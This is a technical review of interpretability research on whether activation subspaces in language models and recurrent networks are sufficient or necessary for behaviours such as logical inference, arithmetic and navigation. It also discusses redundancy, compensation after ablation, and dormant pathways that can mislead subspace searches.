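The subspaces that pass a sufficiency test range from one dimension for judging simple arguments to nearly 2,000 for reproducing a passage of ordinary text. Almost all of these sizes are upper bounds, and the tests differ greatly in what the network must do to pass.

### Logical inference in two language models

Kean and Boix-Adsera found the smallest subspaces. Each of their 10,720 problems states a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model has to answer 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. Given the rule "if A, then B", it is valid to infer B from A, or "not A" from "not B", but invalid to infer A from B, or "not B" from "not A". The same four arguments appear with the rule "if A, then not B". Half of the problems with each kind of rule are valid, so guessing gives 50% accuracy and checking whether the rule contains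 "not" doesn't help.

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B answered without writing out any reasoning first. Kean and Boix-Adsera tested the fitted subspaces on three sets of 256 problems. The first put new content into familiar sentence templates. The second used three families of templates not used in the fitting, including rules that begin with "whenever" and rules about one set being a subset of another. The third replaced the English words with pronounceable made-up ones so that a conclusion's plausibility couldn't influence the answer.

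The rank needed to preserve accuracy fell sharply with depth in both models. Two of 4,096 dimensions were enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and one of 3,840 at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. Averaged over the two models, the intact networks scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the three test sets, and retaining only the subspace gave 0.96 to 0.99. Ablating the same subspace lowered the scores to 0.50 or 0.51, which is chance.

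It makes sense that the required rank falls with depth, because the early layers haven't yet combined the premises. A subspace in those layers has to encode which statements the rule connects, which of them the fact concerns, and whether the fact affirms or denies that statement. In later layers, it may need to encode only the result. Part of the apparent fall in Qwen might come from the search, which had trouble with very large coordinates at layers 6 to 14. But the required rank also falls in Gemma, which has no such coordinates.

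Kean and Boix-Adsera also ran the same edits on other tasks, including recalling words from a list, answering factual questions from the MMLU benchmark, naming the ink colour of a colour word, and multiplying one-digit numbers. When they kept only the logic subspace, accuracy on these tasks fell to chance or below. It can fall below chance because any answer outside the permitted labels counts as wrong. When they ablated the subspace, accuracy hardly changed, and neither did the models' predictions for a passage from Wikipedia. One control task, a pattern-completion puzzle with two options, is uninformative for Qwen because the intact model scored only 54% on it.

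### Does the subspace hold the reasoning or only the verdict?

Kean and Boix-Adsera conclude that the models have specialised machinery for logical inference. Their results also fit a more modest reading, in which earlier layers do the inference and the subspace holds only the result, valid or invalid, which one dimension is enough to represent. The two subspaces also lie close to the layers where linear probes can decode validity almost perfectly (layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma).

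The tests on new templates and made-up words can't separate the two readings, because a verdict could take the same form whatever sentences led to it. The ablation results can't separate them either, because removing either a finished verdict or the machinery would reduce the model to guessing on logic problems and leave other tasks unaffected.

Some evidence suggests that the subspace contains more than a verdict. In a two-dimensional logic subspace of Gemma, activations clustered by argument form as well as by validity. But one dimension was already enough for Gemma, so the later layers may not need the extra detail. Even with one dimension, the edit passes a number at every token position, so the later layers could still be combining several numbers into a verdict. An experiment could test whether one number is enough by keeping the single dimension at the last position, replacing every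 other position's activation with μ, and checking whether accuracy holds.

Another possibility is that the subspace only controls which digit the model prints. To test this, Kean and Boix-Adsera gave the models the same two-option MMLU questions with the options labeled 1 and 2 or A and B. The intact models scored almost the same either way (0.805 and 0.799 for Qwen, 0.851 and 0.857 for Gemma). At the last layer they examined in Qwen, ablating the two-dimensional logic subspace reduced accuracy to 0% with digits but had no effect with letters. Choosing randomly between the digits would have scored about 50%, so the edited model was probably printing something else. In Gemma, the contrast was weaker, and accuracy fell somewhat in every format.

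At layers 22 and 21, by contrast, ablation largely preserved performance on MMLU with digit labels, so the subspaces there don't simply control the output digit. However, Kean and Boix-Adsera changed the labels only for MMLU, not for the logic problems. If the instruction asked for 2 when an argument is valid, the same direction might still track validity, or it might track whichever answer the model is about to output.

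Results on the other tasks suggest that the logic subspaces may represent part of a more general judgement about whether something is the case. With a rank-2 logic subspace retained in Qwen, the ability to tell an English sentence from a string of nonsense words came back at layer 26, while word recall came back only at layer 30. The sentence task, like the logic task, uses 1 for yes and 2 for no, whereas the digits in word recall only label two options. Both retention and ablation at layers 22 and 21 also affected PrOntoQA, the multi-step deduction test, in which 1 again means that a statement is true. This interpretation is tentative, because Qwen's accuracy on PrOntoQA is only 23.6 points above chance without intervention.

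### A set of candidate answers

Todd and colleagues measured the size of the subspace for a richer variable. They trained a four-layer transformer with 1,024-dimensional activations to multiply elements of small algebraic groups. Sixteen symbols stand for the elements, and their meanings change from one sequence to the next, so the network has to work out each product from those it has already seen in the sequence.

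In a group's multiplication table, each element appears exactly once in every row and column. Suppose the sequence contains pf = p, pp = e, pn = f, ee = n and ae = f, and the query is pe. The symbols connected with p and e so far are p, e, f, a and n. Row p already contains p, e and f, and column e already contains n and f, so the answer must be a. The network could solve such queries by keeping a set of candidates and a set of eliminated answers.

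Todd and colleagues looked for the candidate set by swapping subspaces between sequences, trying ten sizes from 2 to 32 dimensions at several places in the network. In the output of the final attention layer, swapping 16 dimensions gave the predicted answer 99.9% of the time. At the input to that layer, even subspaces with more than 16 dimensions reached only about 70%. Sixteen is also the number of symbols, as one would expect if each symbol had its own direction for "is a candidate". Probes within the subspace could detect whether each symbol belonged to the set. The next smaller size tested was 12, so 13, 14 or 15 dimensions might also work.

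The search for a subspace encoding the set of eliminated answers stalled at about 75% accuracy with 16 dimensions. Nearly all the failures involved the identity element, which leaves any element it multiplies unchanged. The network handles those queries by a different mechanism. When Todd and colleagues left them out of the training pairs, accuracy quickly became almost perfect. The search had stalled because the inputs involved two mechanisms, but a researcher who saw only the 75% figure might have concluded that the variable needed more dimensions.

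### Addition in Llama-3 and GPT-2

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-8B-instruct learns a rule from examples. Each prompt gives five pairs of numbers that all differ by the same amount k, from 1 to 30, and then a new number to which the model should add k. The model has to infer k from the examples because the new number gives no clue to it.

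Researchers averaged each attention head's output over many prompts whose examples all added the same number k, then added these averages to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples. If the model added the right k, the averaged outputs must have contained it. An optimiser with a penalty on the number of heads selected 33 of the model's 1,024 heads. Using only those heads gave an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.87 for ordinary prompts with examples. Accuracy was still 0.79 when only three of the 33 heads kept their averages for the specific k and the other 30 were set to their averages over all values of k. Those overall averages can still make the model answer with a number, so the three heads didn't have to supply everything the task requires.

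In each of the three heads, Hu and colleagues found a six-dimensional subspace that encodes k. Activity in four dimensions repeats as k increases, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and so tracks the units digit. For example, a pattern with period 10 is the same for 3, 13 and 23. The other two dimensions vary slowly with k and distinguish these numbers. A single dimension could in principle store a number from 1 to 30, so the size of the subspace depends on how the network encodes k as well as on the amount of information. The accuracy of 0.79 is for the heads' full outputs, so it doesn't measure how much the six-dimensional parts preserve by themselves.

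The model can sometimes answer correctly without the three heads. Replacing their outputs with averages in ordinary five-example prompts reduced accuracy to 0.43, still far better than guessing among 30 values of k. Replacing the outputs of three other heads chosen at random from the 33 almost never reduced accuracy below 0.86.

Pîslar and colleagues swapped 256-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 small to transfer the sum of three numbers, but they didn't look for the smallest size that would work. Subspaces of 64 and 128 dimensions gave similar results, so 256 is probably far more than necessary. (Their paper gives the full residual stream as 5 × 768 dimensions, but the prompt has six tokens, which makes 4,608.)

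At the network's input, 27 dimensions are enough for an exact result. The prompts differ only in three tokens, each with ten possible values. The differences among ten vectors span at most nine dimensions, so the differences among prompts span at most 27. Swapping that subspace turns one prompt's input into the other's, so the output changes to match, whatever the network does afterwards. Success with 256 dimensions in the earliest layers is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-2 adds. Success in later layers is more informative, because nonlinear processing could have spread the 1,000 possible prompts over many more directions.

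### Recurrent networks

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained a network of 512 units to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. Its speed varied randomly from step to step. On half of the trials, no signal marked the zone, so the network had to estimate its own location by adding up its past speeds.

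Hawes and Nolan computed the principal components of the hidden state, the vector that carries the network's memory from one step to the next. At every time step they kept the first few and set the rest to their averages, which is retention with the average as the reference value. The number needed depended on the standard:

| Requirement | Principal components |
|---|---|
| A separate decoder can read the location from unedited activity | 2 |
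| The edited network tracks its location, but with impaired behaviour | 4 |
| The edited network earns more than 99% of rewards at the speeds used in training | 15 |
| The edited network earns more than 99% of rewards at new speeds | More than 35 |

Full performance requires more than twice as many components when the speeds differ from those in training. The third component, for instance, seemed to matter only at these new speeds.

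Fifteen components are probably not the minimum at familiar speeds, because the first 15 include one that the network hardly needs there. The sixth component, by contrast, accounts for only 4.1% of the variance, but setting it to its average reduced performance on trials without a signal by 93%. A learned subspace could leave out the unimportant components and combine the others, so it might have fewer than 15 dimensions.

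Hawes and Nolan also split the recurrent weight matrix W into 512 simple patterns and found that the network needed at least the 224 strongest to earn more than 99% of rewards. They conclude that precise behaviour requires high-rank connections. But their result with 15 components suggests that a matrix of much lower rank would be enough at the training speeds. If P is the projection onto those components, keeping only those components has the same effect on the next step as replacing W with WP, whose rank is at most 15, and adding a constant input. The output layers would also have to receive the projected activity. Choosing patterns by their strength in the weights therefore exaggerates the rank the task needs, as Krause and colleagues also found in their recurrent networks.

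Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, tested sufficiency by inserting hidden states. One of their networks learned to navigate 10 × 10 mazes while seeing only the nearest squares. It attempted each maze repeatedly and kept its hidden state between attempts. It typically explored for about 250 steps before settling into an efficient route. When it started with a hidden state from a run that had already settled, it typically took about 50 steps.

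Li and colleagues then matched hidden states with routes using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated directions in two datasets. When they kept only the directions most strongly shared with the routes and randomised the rest of the hidden state, the typical time was still about 50 steps. When they randomised only the shared directions, it returned to about 250. In trained networks, the first ten pairs of directions all had correlations above 0.7. In an untrained network forced to produce the same actions, the correlations fell sharply after the third pair.

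The random values make this a harsher test than filling in an average, but the edit happens only once, at the start of an attempt. Li and colleagues also found that trained networks return to their usual cycle of activity after a disturbance, so the network may rebuild some of the randomised part from the retained directions and its inputs from the maze. Hawes and Nolan's edit prevents this by removing the same components at every step.

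### A subspace for a single text

An informal test on Llama-3-8B found a far larger subspace. The experimenter collected the residual stream vectors from every token and every layer for one short passage, then used singular value decomposition to rank directions by how much of these vectors they accounted for. The experimenter then kept only the top n directions throughout the network and measured how probable the model found the original passage. The passage became as probable as in the intact model only when n reached 1,886 of the model's 4,096 dimensions.

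This doesn't show that the passage needs 1,886 dimensions. A passage of T tokens has T activation vectors at each layer, so a subspace of at most T dimensions contains them all, and keeping only that subspace changes nothing. If one subspace has to serve all 32 layers, 32T dimensions are always enough. For a passage of 60 tokens that is 1,920, so a result of 1,886 would be close to the most any method could need. The ranking also ignores which directions affect the output, and the projection sets whatever it removes to zero.

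The subspaces for four different passages overlapped about as much as random subspaces of the same sizes would. Across roughly 1,200 generated texts, even the least-used direction belonged to about half of the subspaces. Each subspace covered so much of the space that frequent overlap was almost inevitable. The test therefore can't rule out small subspaces that serve particular topics.

### Why the sizes differ

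The table sets out the conditions behind each size.

| Finding | Size | Breadth of task | Depth | Output | Tolerance | Inputs tested | Fixed or fitted to each text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen3-8B | 2 of 4,096 at each position | One-step arguments | Layer 22 of 36 | 1 or 2 | Near-intact accuracy | New content, templates and made-up words | Fixed |
| Logic, Gemma-4-12B | 1 of 3,840 at each position | One-step arguments | Layer 21 of 48 | 1 or 2 | Near-intact accuracy | New content, templates and made-up words | Fixed |
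| Candidate set, small transformer | 16 of 1,024 | One variable | Final attention output | One of 16 symbols | 99.9% of swaps correct | Products solvable by elimination | Fixed |
| Addition from examples, Llama-3-8B | 6 in each of three heads | One variable, k | Layers 13 and 15 | A number up to 130 | 0.79 against 0.87, using full head outputs | k from 1 to 30 | Fixed |
| Sum of three numbers, GPT-2 small | 256 of 4,608 for the whole prompt | Whole task | Every layer | A sum from 3 to 30 | All swaps correct | Numbers from 1 to 10 | Fixed |
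| Track navigation, recurrent network | 15 of 512, or more than 35 | Whole task | Hidden state, every step | Stop or go | Over 99% of rewards | Training speeds, or new speeds | Fixed |
| Maze navigation, recurrent network | Directions most shared with routes | Memory of a route | Hidden state, first step only | Four moves | Same typical time, about 50 steps | Mazes the network had already solved | Fixed |
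| Single passage, Llama-3-8B | 1,886 of 4,096 | Ordinary text | All layers | Any token | Passage as probable as in the intact model | The same passage | Fitted |

Much of the range in subspace size comes from the breadth of the task and the format of its output. A choice between two answers can depend on a single number, while sixteen possible symbols have fifteen independent differences between their scores, which is close to the size of the candidate set. Ordinary text can involve the whole vocabulary and many abilities at once, and the rough estimate of 1,990 causal dimensions for general text in Gemma-2-2B is of the same order of magnitude as the single-text result. However, the output format doesn't set a strict minimum on subspace size when the later layers are nonlinear.

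The number of dimensions needed can also depend on depth, as the fall in rank for logic shows. The GPT-2 experiment couldn't reveal such a trend because 256 dimensions were enough at every layer. Testing smaller subspaces might show the number needed changing from layer to layer.

The studies also count dimensions differently. The plane in Qwen has two dimensions at every position, or 120 for a 60-token prompt, whereas the dimensions of GPT-2's subspaces are counted once for the entire prompt. For a prompt of that length, even a 64-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 is smaller than the plane in Qwen.

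The result a study reports can depend on its tolerance. The three addition heads reach about 91% of the model's ordinary accuracy, so they would pass a 90% threshold but fail a 95% one. The choice of inputs can matter just as much. Kean and Boix-Adsera's fixed logic subspace passed on new sentences and made-up words, but they fitted and tested it on single-step arguments. Longer arguments might require the network to hold intermediate conclusions at the same layer, and then a plane might not be enough.

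The single-text subspace is the largest in the table, although a subspace fitted to one text should be smaller because it can leave out directions that only other texts use. Its size probably results more from ranking directions by variance, using one subspace for all layers and requiring fully intact performance than from the passage itself. A direct comparison would use the same layer, tolerance and reference value throughout, and would learn one subspace for each text and another for all the texts together.

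## Is a sufficient subspace also necessary?

A sufficient subspace need not be necessary, because the directions outside it may be able to support the same behaviour. Ablating a subspace keeps its orthogonal complement, which contains all the directions perpendicular to it, so ablation is also a retention test of the complement. If the behaviour survives the ablation, the complement is sufficient too.

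Suppose every activation has the form h = (s, s, n), where s is 1 or −1 and n is noise, and the later layers output sign(h₁ + h₂). The correct output is s. With zero as the reference value, four lines give these results.

| Line | Output when retained | Output when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | s | s |
| Second coordinate | s | s |
| Diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 | s | 0 |
| Third coordinate | 0 | s |

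Either of the first two coordinates is sufficient, but neither is necessary. More generally, a line in the plane of these coordinates can lie at any angle θ to the first. Retaining only that line changes the sum h₁ + h₂ from 2s to s(1 + sin 2θ), and ablating it changes the sum to s(1 − sin 2θ). Every such line except the one at −45 degrees is therefore sufficient, but only the diagonal, at 45 degrees, is necessary.

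A search that must preserve the sum has to settle on 45 degrees, because no other line in the plane gives 2s, but a search that checks only the answer can settle elsewhere. This may help explain why Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic subspaces, which were fitted for retention by matching full probabilities, also proved necessary.

### Several sufficient subspaces in one layer

Functional Component Analysis (FCA) isolates functionally sufficient projections in a network's activations. *Discovering Functionally Sufficient Projections with Functional Component Analysis* applied it to multilayer perceptrons in a synthetic case study and found several mutually perpendicular projections that each produced the same behaviour. The paper presents this as a caution about claims of necessity. A researcher who had found only one of these projections could easily have mistaken it for the network's only mechanism.

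The published code, grantsrb's *fca*, includes an example of the search. It freezes a small network, starts with one direction in a 24-unit layer, allows up to ten, and sets an accuracy threshold of 0.99. The code keeps the directions perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt process, which removes each new vector's components along the earlier ones.

The amount of redundancy probably depends on both the particular network and the task. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks and simulated nonlinear ones, and found that networks can compute the same function with different representations. Robustness to noise in the weights forced a network's representation to reflect the task, but robustness to noisy inputs and good generalisation did not. Two networks that behave identically could therefore contain different numbers of sufficient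 subspaces.

### Searching again in the complement

To look for further sufficient subspaces, a researcher can repeat the search while excluding what it has already found.

1. Find a sufficient subspace, confirm it on fresh inputs, and store its basis as the columns of a matrix Q.
2. Search again in the complement. At each training step, replace the unconstrained matrix V with (I − QQᵀ)V before making its columns orthonormal, so that the new subspace is perpendicular to everything in Q.
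3. If the new subspace passes, add its basis to Q and return to step 2.
4. Stop when ablating all of Q destroys the behaviour, or when the searches in the complement fail at every rank tried.

The ablation check in step 4 needs no training. If the behaviour survives the ablation, the complement as a whole is still sufficient. In that case, a failed search means only that the optimiser found no small sufficient subspace in the complement.

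The new subspace has to be exactly orthogonal to the excluded directions. If it overlaps slightly with one of them, it could pass the sufficiency test by reusing the signal along that direction, especially if that signal is large. According to grantsrb, the code's default method can lose orthogonality above about 100 directions, and the code provides a function to correct this.

The number of subspaces found is hard to interpret because it depends on which one the search finds first. In the toy network, a search that finds the first coordinate can then find the second, for a total of two. A search that finds the diagonal first leaves only the noise and the direction (1, −1, 0), along which the activation is always zero, so it finds only one.

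The search can even find three perpendicular sufficient lines, although the network has only two copies of s. As long as the noise stays between −1 and 1, three perpendicular lines that each lie about 55 degrees from the diagonal all give the right answer. Without noise, retaining only a line at an angle φ to the diagonal shrinks h₁ + h₂ to cos²φ of its original size. These fractions add up to 1 for three perpendicular lines in this space, so three lines at equal angles each keep a third of the signal, which is enough to determine its sign.

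Requiring the retained subspace to preserve the size of the signal would prevent this. The fractions of the signal kept by perpendicular lines add up to at most 1, so at most one line can keep more than half. This argument assumes that the later layers add up the signal along the same direction in which it varies, so it may not hold in a trained network. Even so, an accuracy threshold alone can't distinguish several copies of a signal from one signal divided among several lines.

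Researchers can check a search procedure on systems whose redundancy they already know. The test cases in *ApproxBrain* include a pair of neurons where either one is enough, a pair that works only together, and two separate sets that are each sufficient. For systems of up to 12 neurons, *ApproxBrain* tries every subset, at most 4,096, so the correct answer is known. Nobody can list every subspace this way, but a researcher could plant a known number of copies in a small network and see how many the repeated search finds.

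### Copies that the network doesn't use

Some redundant information can't support the behaviour at all. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, propose a theory in which a large population of neurons computes with a few latent variables. They argue that redundancy in the neural code follows from such a system's ability to approximate any dynamics of those variables. In the simplest case, with one latent variable κ and N neurons,

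κ = (1/N) Σ nᵢrᵢ and rᵢ = tanh(mᵢκ),

where rᵢ is the activity of neuron i, the weight nᵢ determines how much the neuron contributes to κ, and the weight mᵢ determines how strongly it responds to κ. The second equation describes how the neurons are tuned when they receive no outside input.

A neuron with mᵢ ≠ 0 and nᵢ = 0 tracks κ without affecting it. Dinc and colleagues added 100 such neurons to a network that remembers two bits, along with random connections among all the neurons. Perturbing the original neurons changed the stored bits as expected, but perturbing the added ones did not.

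The added neurons carry a copy of κ that a probe could read, but the copy isn't sufficient. Before the random connections are added, the network's recurrent weights read activity only along the vector n, so retaining only a subspace perpendicular to n sets κ to zero. A repeated retention search would correctly exclude the copy. Dinc and colleagues found few if any such neurons in networks they had trained to remember three bits, so training on a single task doesn't necessarily produce them.

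Damage after an ablation shows that the rest of the network, left as it is, can't perform the function, but the information may still exist elsewhere in the network. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes an artificial system in which some components have an inactive duplicate. Removing the active component impairs the system's function, and substituting the duplicate restores it. The active component is therefore necessary in the system as it is wired, even though the system contains a replacement.

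### Compensation after ablation

When a researcher ablates one component of a language model, later components often partly compensate. Ablating a subspace at a complete cut, unlike ablating a single attention head, leaves later components with only the information in the complement. If the behaviour survives, the complement is therefore sufficient, even if later components compensated.

In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write that name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the other. The margin was 2.57 in the intact model, and ablating all three heads changed it by only 0.28. Ablating the name movers together with eight backup heads identified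 in earlier work did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Tests on the intact model can miss a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same lack of effect when ablated alone. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary set, and ranks candidates by

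growth = (size of effect with the primary set removed) − (size of effect with it present).

In the toy network, ablating the second coordinate has no effect while the first is intact, but it destroys the answer once the first has been ablated. Ablating the noise has no effect whether or not the first coordinate has been ablated.

On GPT-2 small, the ranking placed a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered that rate to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage that does. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top-ranked heads at their original outputs, the margin fell sharply, so those heads produced much of the compensation. Backup subspaces could be identified the same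 way, by comparing the effect of ablating each candidate before and after removing the first subspace found.

Ahmad and colleagues give a different explanation, in which no backup component becomes active after the ablation. Suppose one component adds 10 to the score for the right answer, and a later component always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds, leaving a score of 6. Ablating the first component removes both contributions, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The drop is smaller because the second component no longer has anything to subtract, though it can look as if that component compensated for the loss.

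To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in one or two important neurons while a model judged whether statements were true. If later components acted as emergency backups, their contribution should stay flat until the signal had weakened enough and then rise. Instead, it followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ runs, as before, from 1 for the untouched signal to −1 for a full swap, and "own" is the component's contribution at 0, when no signal is left. Across four models, 68 of 81 later directions had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the direction opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of about 9% of each direction's range. The evidence covers a single task, and they chose the directions for their links to words about truth and falsehood,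 so the proportion of opposing directions may not be typical.

The two explanations may be compatible. A component with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 when the signal is removed. It would look like a dormant backup even though its slope never changes. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed a straight line, and all seven had negative slopes.

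Both kinds of response also appear in Pythia-410M, another small language model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt, one after another. As more heads were removed, the net contribution of the backup heads grew, and other heads that normally suppress copied words did so less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression was left.

Compensation makes a small drop in performance hard to interpret. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, swapping the signal in the important neurons for its opposite removed 53 to 57% of the models' total preference for the right answer. The models still favoured the right answer on average, so those neurons weren't necessary by the strict definition.

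A large drop can be ambiguous too, because any sufficiently large edit may disrupt a network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this by comparing each ablation in a vision model with edits of the same size that are unrelated to what the ablated block computed. It found that compensation depended on the block's content, not the edit's size. A similar control for a subspace would move the activation as far as the ablation does, but in a random direction.

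### Double dissociation

Another check on ablation is whether it leaves other abilities intact. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region impairs function A but not B, and damage to another region impairs B but not A. This rules out the possibility that one function is simply more fragile than the other. Saha and colleagues measure double dissociation between subspaces with the index described earlier, which is the smaller intended drop in accuracy minus the larger unintended drop.

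For the recurrent networks that report either motion or colour, they measured the following accuracies, averaged over networks. Chance is 50%.

| Ablated part | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger unintended drop is 3.6, so these averages give an index of about 0.28. Each subspace is close to necessary for its own task and nearly irrelevant to the other task.

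However, the two subspaces aren't sufficient, even together. Ablating everything else preserved only about 60% of the networks' advantage over chance. Saha and colleagues conclude that the remainder contains or supports information that both tasks share or that is redundant. It may also include the signal for which task to do. A network that lost that signal and picked a task at random would be right about 87% of the time when it picked the correct task and 50% of the time otherwise. Its overall accuracy would be about 69%, close to the measured 72%.

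The kind of subspace allowed can affect whether a separation appears. The table includes scores for groups of neurons alongside those for perpendicular and oblique subspaces. For the networks trained on 11 tasks, the index below is for one pair of unrelated tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger.

| Networks | Groups of neurons | Perpendicular subspaces | Oblique subspaces |
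|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks, softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 11 tasks, tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion and colour, tanh | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.28 |

In the tanh networks trained on 11 tasks, about 30% of neurons varied mainly with one task of the pair, but ablating neurons chosen by this preference produced no double dissociation. Searching for a better grouping of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. A researcher who looked only at neurons would have wrongly concluded that the two tasks share mechanisms. Requiring subspaces to be orthogonal can also hide a real separation, and would have led to the same mistake in the motion and colour networks.

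The search can also miss a separation. An oblique search can choose any perpendicular split, yet the softplus networks scored slightly lower with oblique subspaces than with perpendicular ones, so the oblique search evidently missed a better solution.

The method doesn't always find a separation. When the two tasks required the same comparison and differed only in that one added a delay, the highest index for any oblique split was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. This makes sense because damage to the shared comparison should harm both tasks. Saha and colleagues didn't ablate the subspaces they found in vision and language models, so they didn't test whether those subspaces are necessary.

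### What retention and ablation establish together

The table shows the four possible combinations of results from the two tests, for a fixed layer, reference value and set of inputs. It omits intermediate scores.

| Retaining the subspace | Ablating the subspace | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves the behaviour | Leaves it intact | The subspace and its complement are each sufficient |
| Preserves the behaviour | Destroys it | The subspace is sufficient and its complement is not |
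| Loses the behaviour | Destroys it | The behaviour needs directions from both the subspace and its complement |
| Loses the behaviour | Leaves it intact | The complement is sufficient and the subspace is not |

Some circuit studies require both tests. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) calls a circuit functionally faithful if it performs well in isolation, and functionally complete if removing it reduces the model's performance to roughly random levels. The logic subspaces in Qwen and Gemma passed the equivalent tests.

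A subspace can pass both tests without being the only sufficient one. Suppose the activation is s(1, 1, 1) and the later layers compute h₁ + h₂ − h₃, so the correct output is s. Retaining only the first coordinate gives s, and ablating it gives s − s = 0, so it is both sufficient and necessary. The same is true of the second coordinate, although the two are perpendicular. Ablating the first coordinate leaves the right value in the second, but the third cancels it.

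If adding directions to a sufficient subspace never makes it insufficient, then an ablation that destroys the behaviour rules out every sufficient subspace perpendicular to the one removed. Any such subspace would make the whole orthogonal complement sufficient, so the ablation would do no damage. The ablation doesn't rule out sufficient subspaces at other angles. In the network that computes sign(h₁ + h₂), for example, the diagonal passes both the sufficiency and ablation tests, but the first coordinate is also sufficient.

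When several subspaces of the same size are sufficient, a researcher can choose the one whose ablation does the most damage. In that network, this selects the diagonal, which contains everything the later layers use. But this method may also select directions whose removal disrupts the network in general, so ablating the chosen subspace should leave unrelated tasks unharmed.

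## Can a subspace pass the test if the network does not use it?

Yes, a subspace can preserve a behaviour by carrying the signal along a route that the network doesn't normally use. The subspace is then sufficient, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network relies on it.

### Dormant pathways

Suppose every activation has the form h = (s, s, 0), where s is 1 or −1, and the later layers output sign(h₁ + h₃). The network gets its answer from h₁. The later layers do not read h₂, although it also equals s. They do read h₃, but it is always zero.

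Keeping only the line along (0, 1, 1)/√2, with zero as the reference value, gives (0, s/2, s/2). The output is still s, even though the edit has erased the only coordinate the network used. The projection moves half of the signal from h₂ into h₃, where the later layers can use it.

Ablation exposes the problem in this network, but not if the later layers read h₃ twice as strongly:

| Edit to the line along (0, 1, 1)/√2 | Edited activation | sign(h₁ + h₃) | sign(h₁ + 2h₃) |
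|---|---|---|---|
| None | (s, s, 0) | s | s |
| Retain it | (0, s/2, s/2) | s | s |
| Ablate it | (s, s/2, −s/2) | s | 0 |
| Swap in its value from an input with the opposite s | (s, 0, −s) | 0 | −s |

In the last column, the line passes the retention, ablation and swap tests, although it is perpendicular to the coordinate that the network uses. Ablation changes the score, h₁ + 2h₃, only because it writes −s/2 into h₃, which cancels h₁. Checking the size of the score wouldn't reveal this either, because it equals s both before and after retention.

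A subspace the network does not use can pass a retention test more easily than a swap test. Retention removes h₁, so h₃ decides the answer if it has any positive weight, however small. A swap leaves h₁ in place, so the weight on h₃ must be greater than 1 to flip the answer. Resampling the removed part from an input with the opposite answer makes retention as strict as a swap.

### The evidence from GPT-2

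*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem for swaps. In the paper's terms, a direction like h₂ is causally disconnected and one like h₃ is dormant. A swap along a mixture of the two activates a dormant pathway.

They looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using the earlier task with Mary and John, in which the model has to name the person mentioned only once. The model's answer depends partly on whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so changing the activations along at least 2,304 dimensions has no effect on its output.

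Distributed alignment search (DAS) nevertheless found a direction in those hidden activations that seemed to encode the position of the repeated name. The table compares this direction with one found in the residual stream after the same layer. A fall of more than 100% means the model ended up scoring the wrong name above the correct one on average.

| Part swapped | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
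|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its component that the output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its component that the name-mover heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the component that the network ignores eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect. Swapping the whole MLP activation, which can't separate that component from the direction's other component, doesn't reproduce the effect. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Subspaces of 100 dimensions showed the same problem.

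Makelov and colleagues expect this to happen in any unused MLP that sits between two components when the earlier one sends a signal to the later one through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden activations will usually vary with the signal, and its output weights can usually write in the direction that the later component reads. DAS only has to combine a hidden direction that varies with the signal and one that writes to the later component. As evidence, they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

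GPT-2 XL's recall of facts shows a similar pattern. Swapping the activation along one direction in an MLP could change the location the model gave for the Eiffel Tower, but removing the component of that direction that the output weights map to zero eliminated the effect. This may explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact even when the layer doesn't seem to store it.

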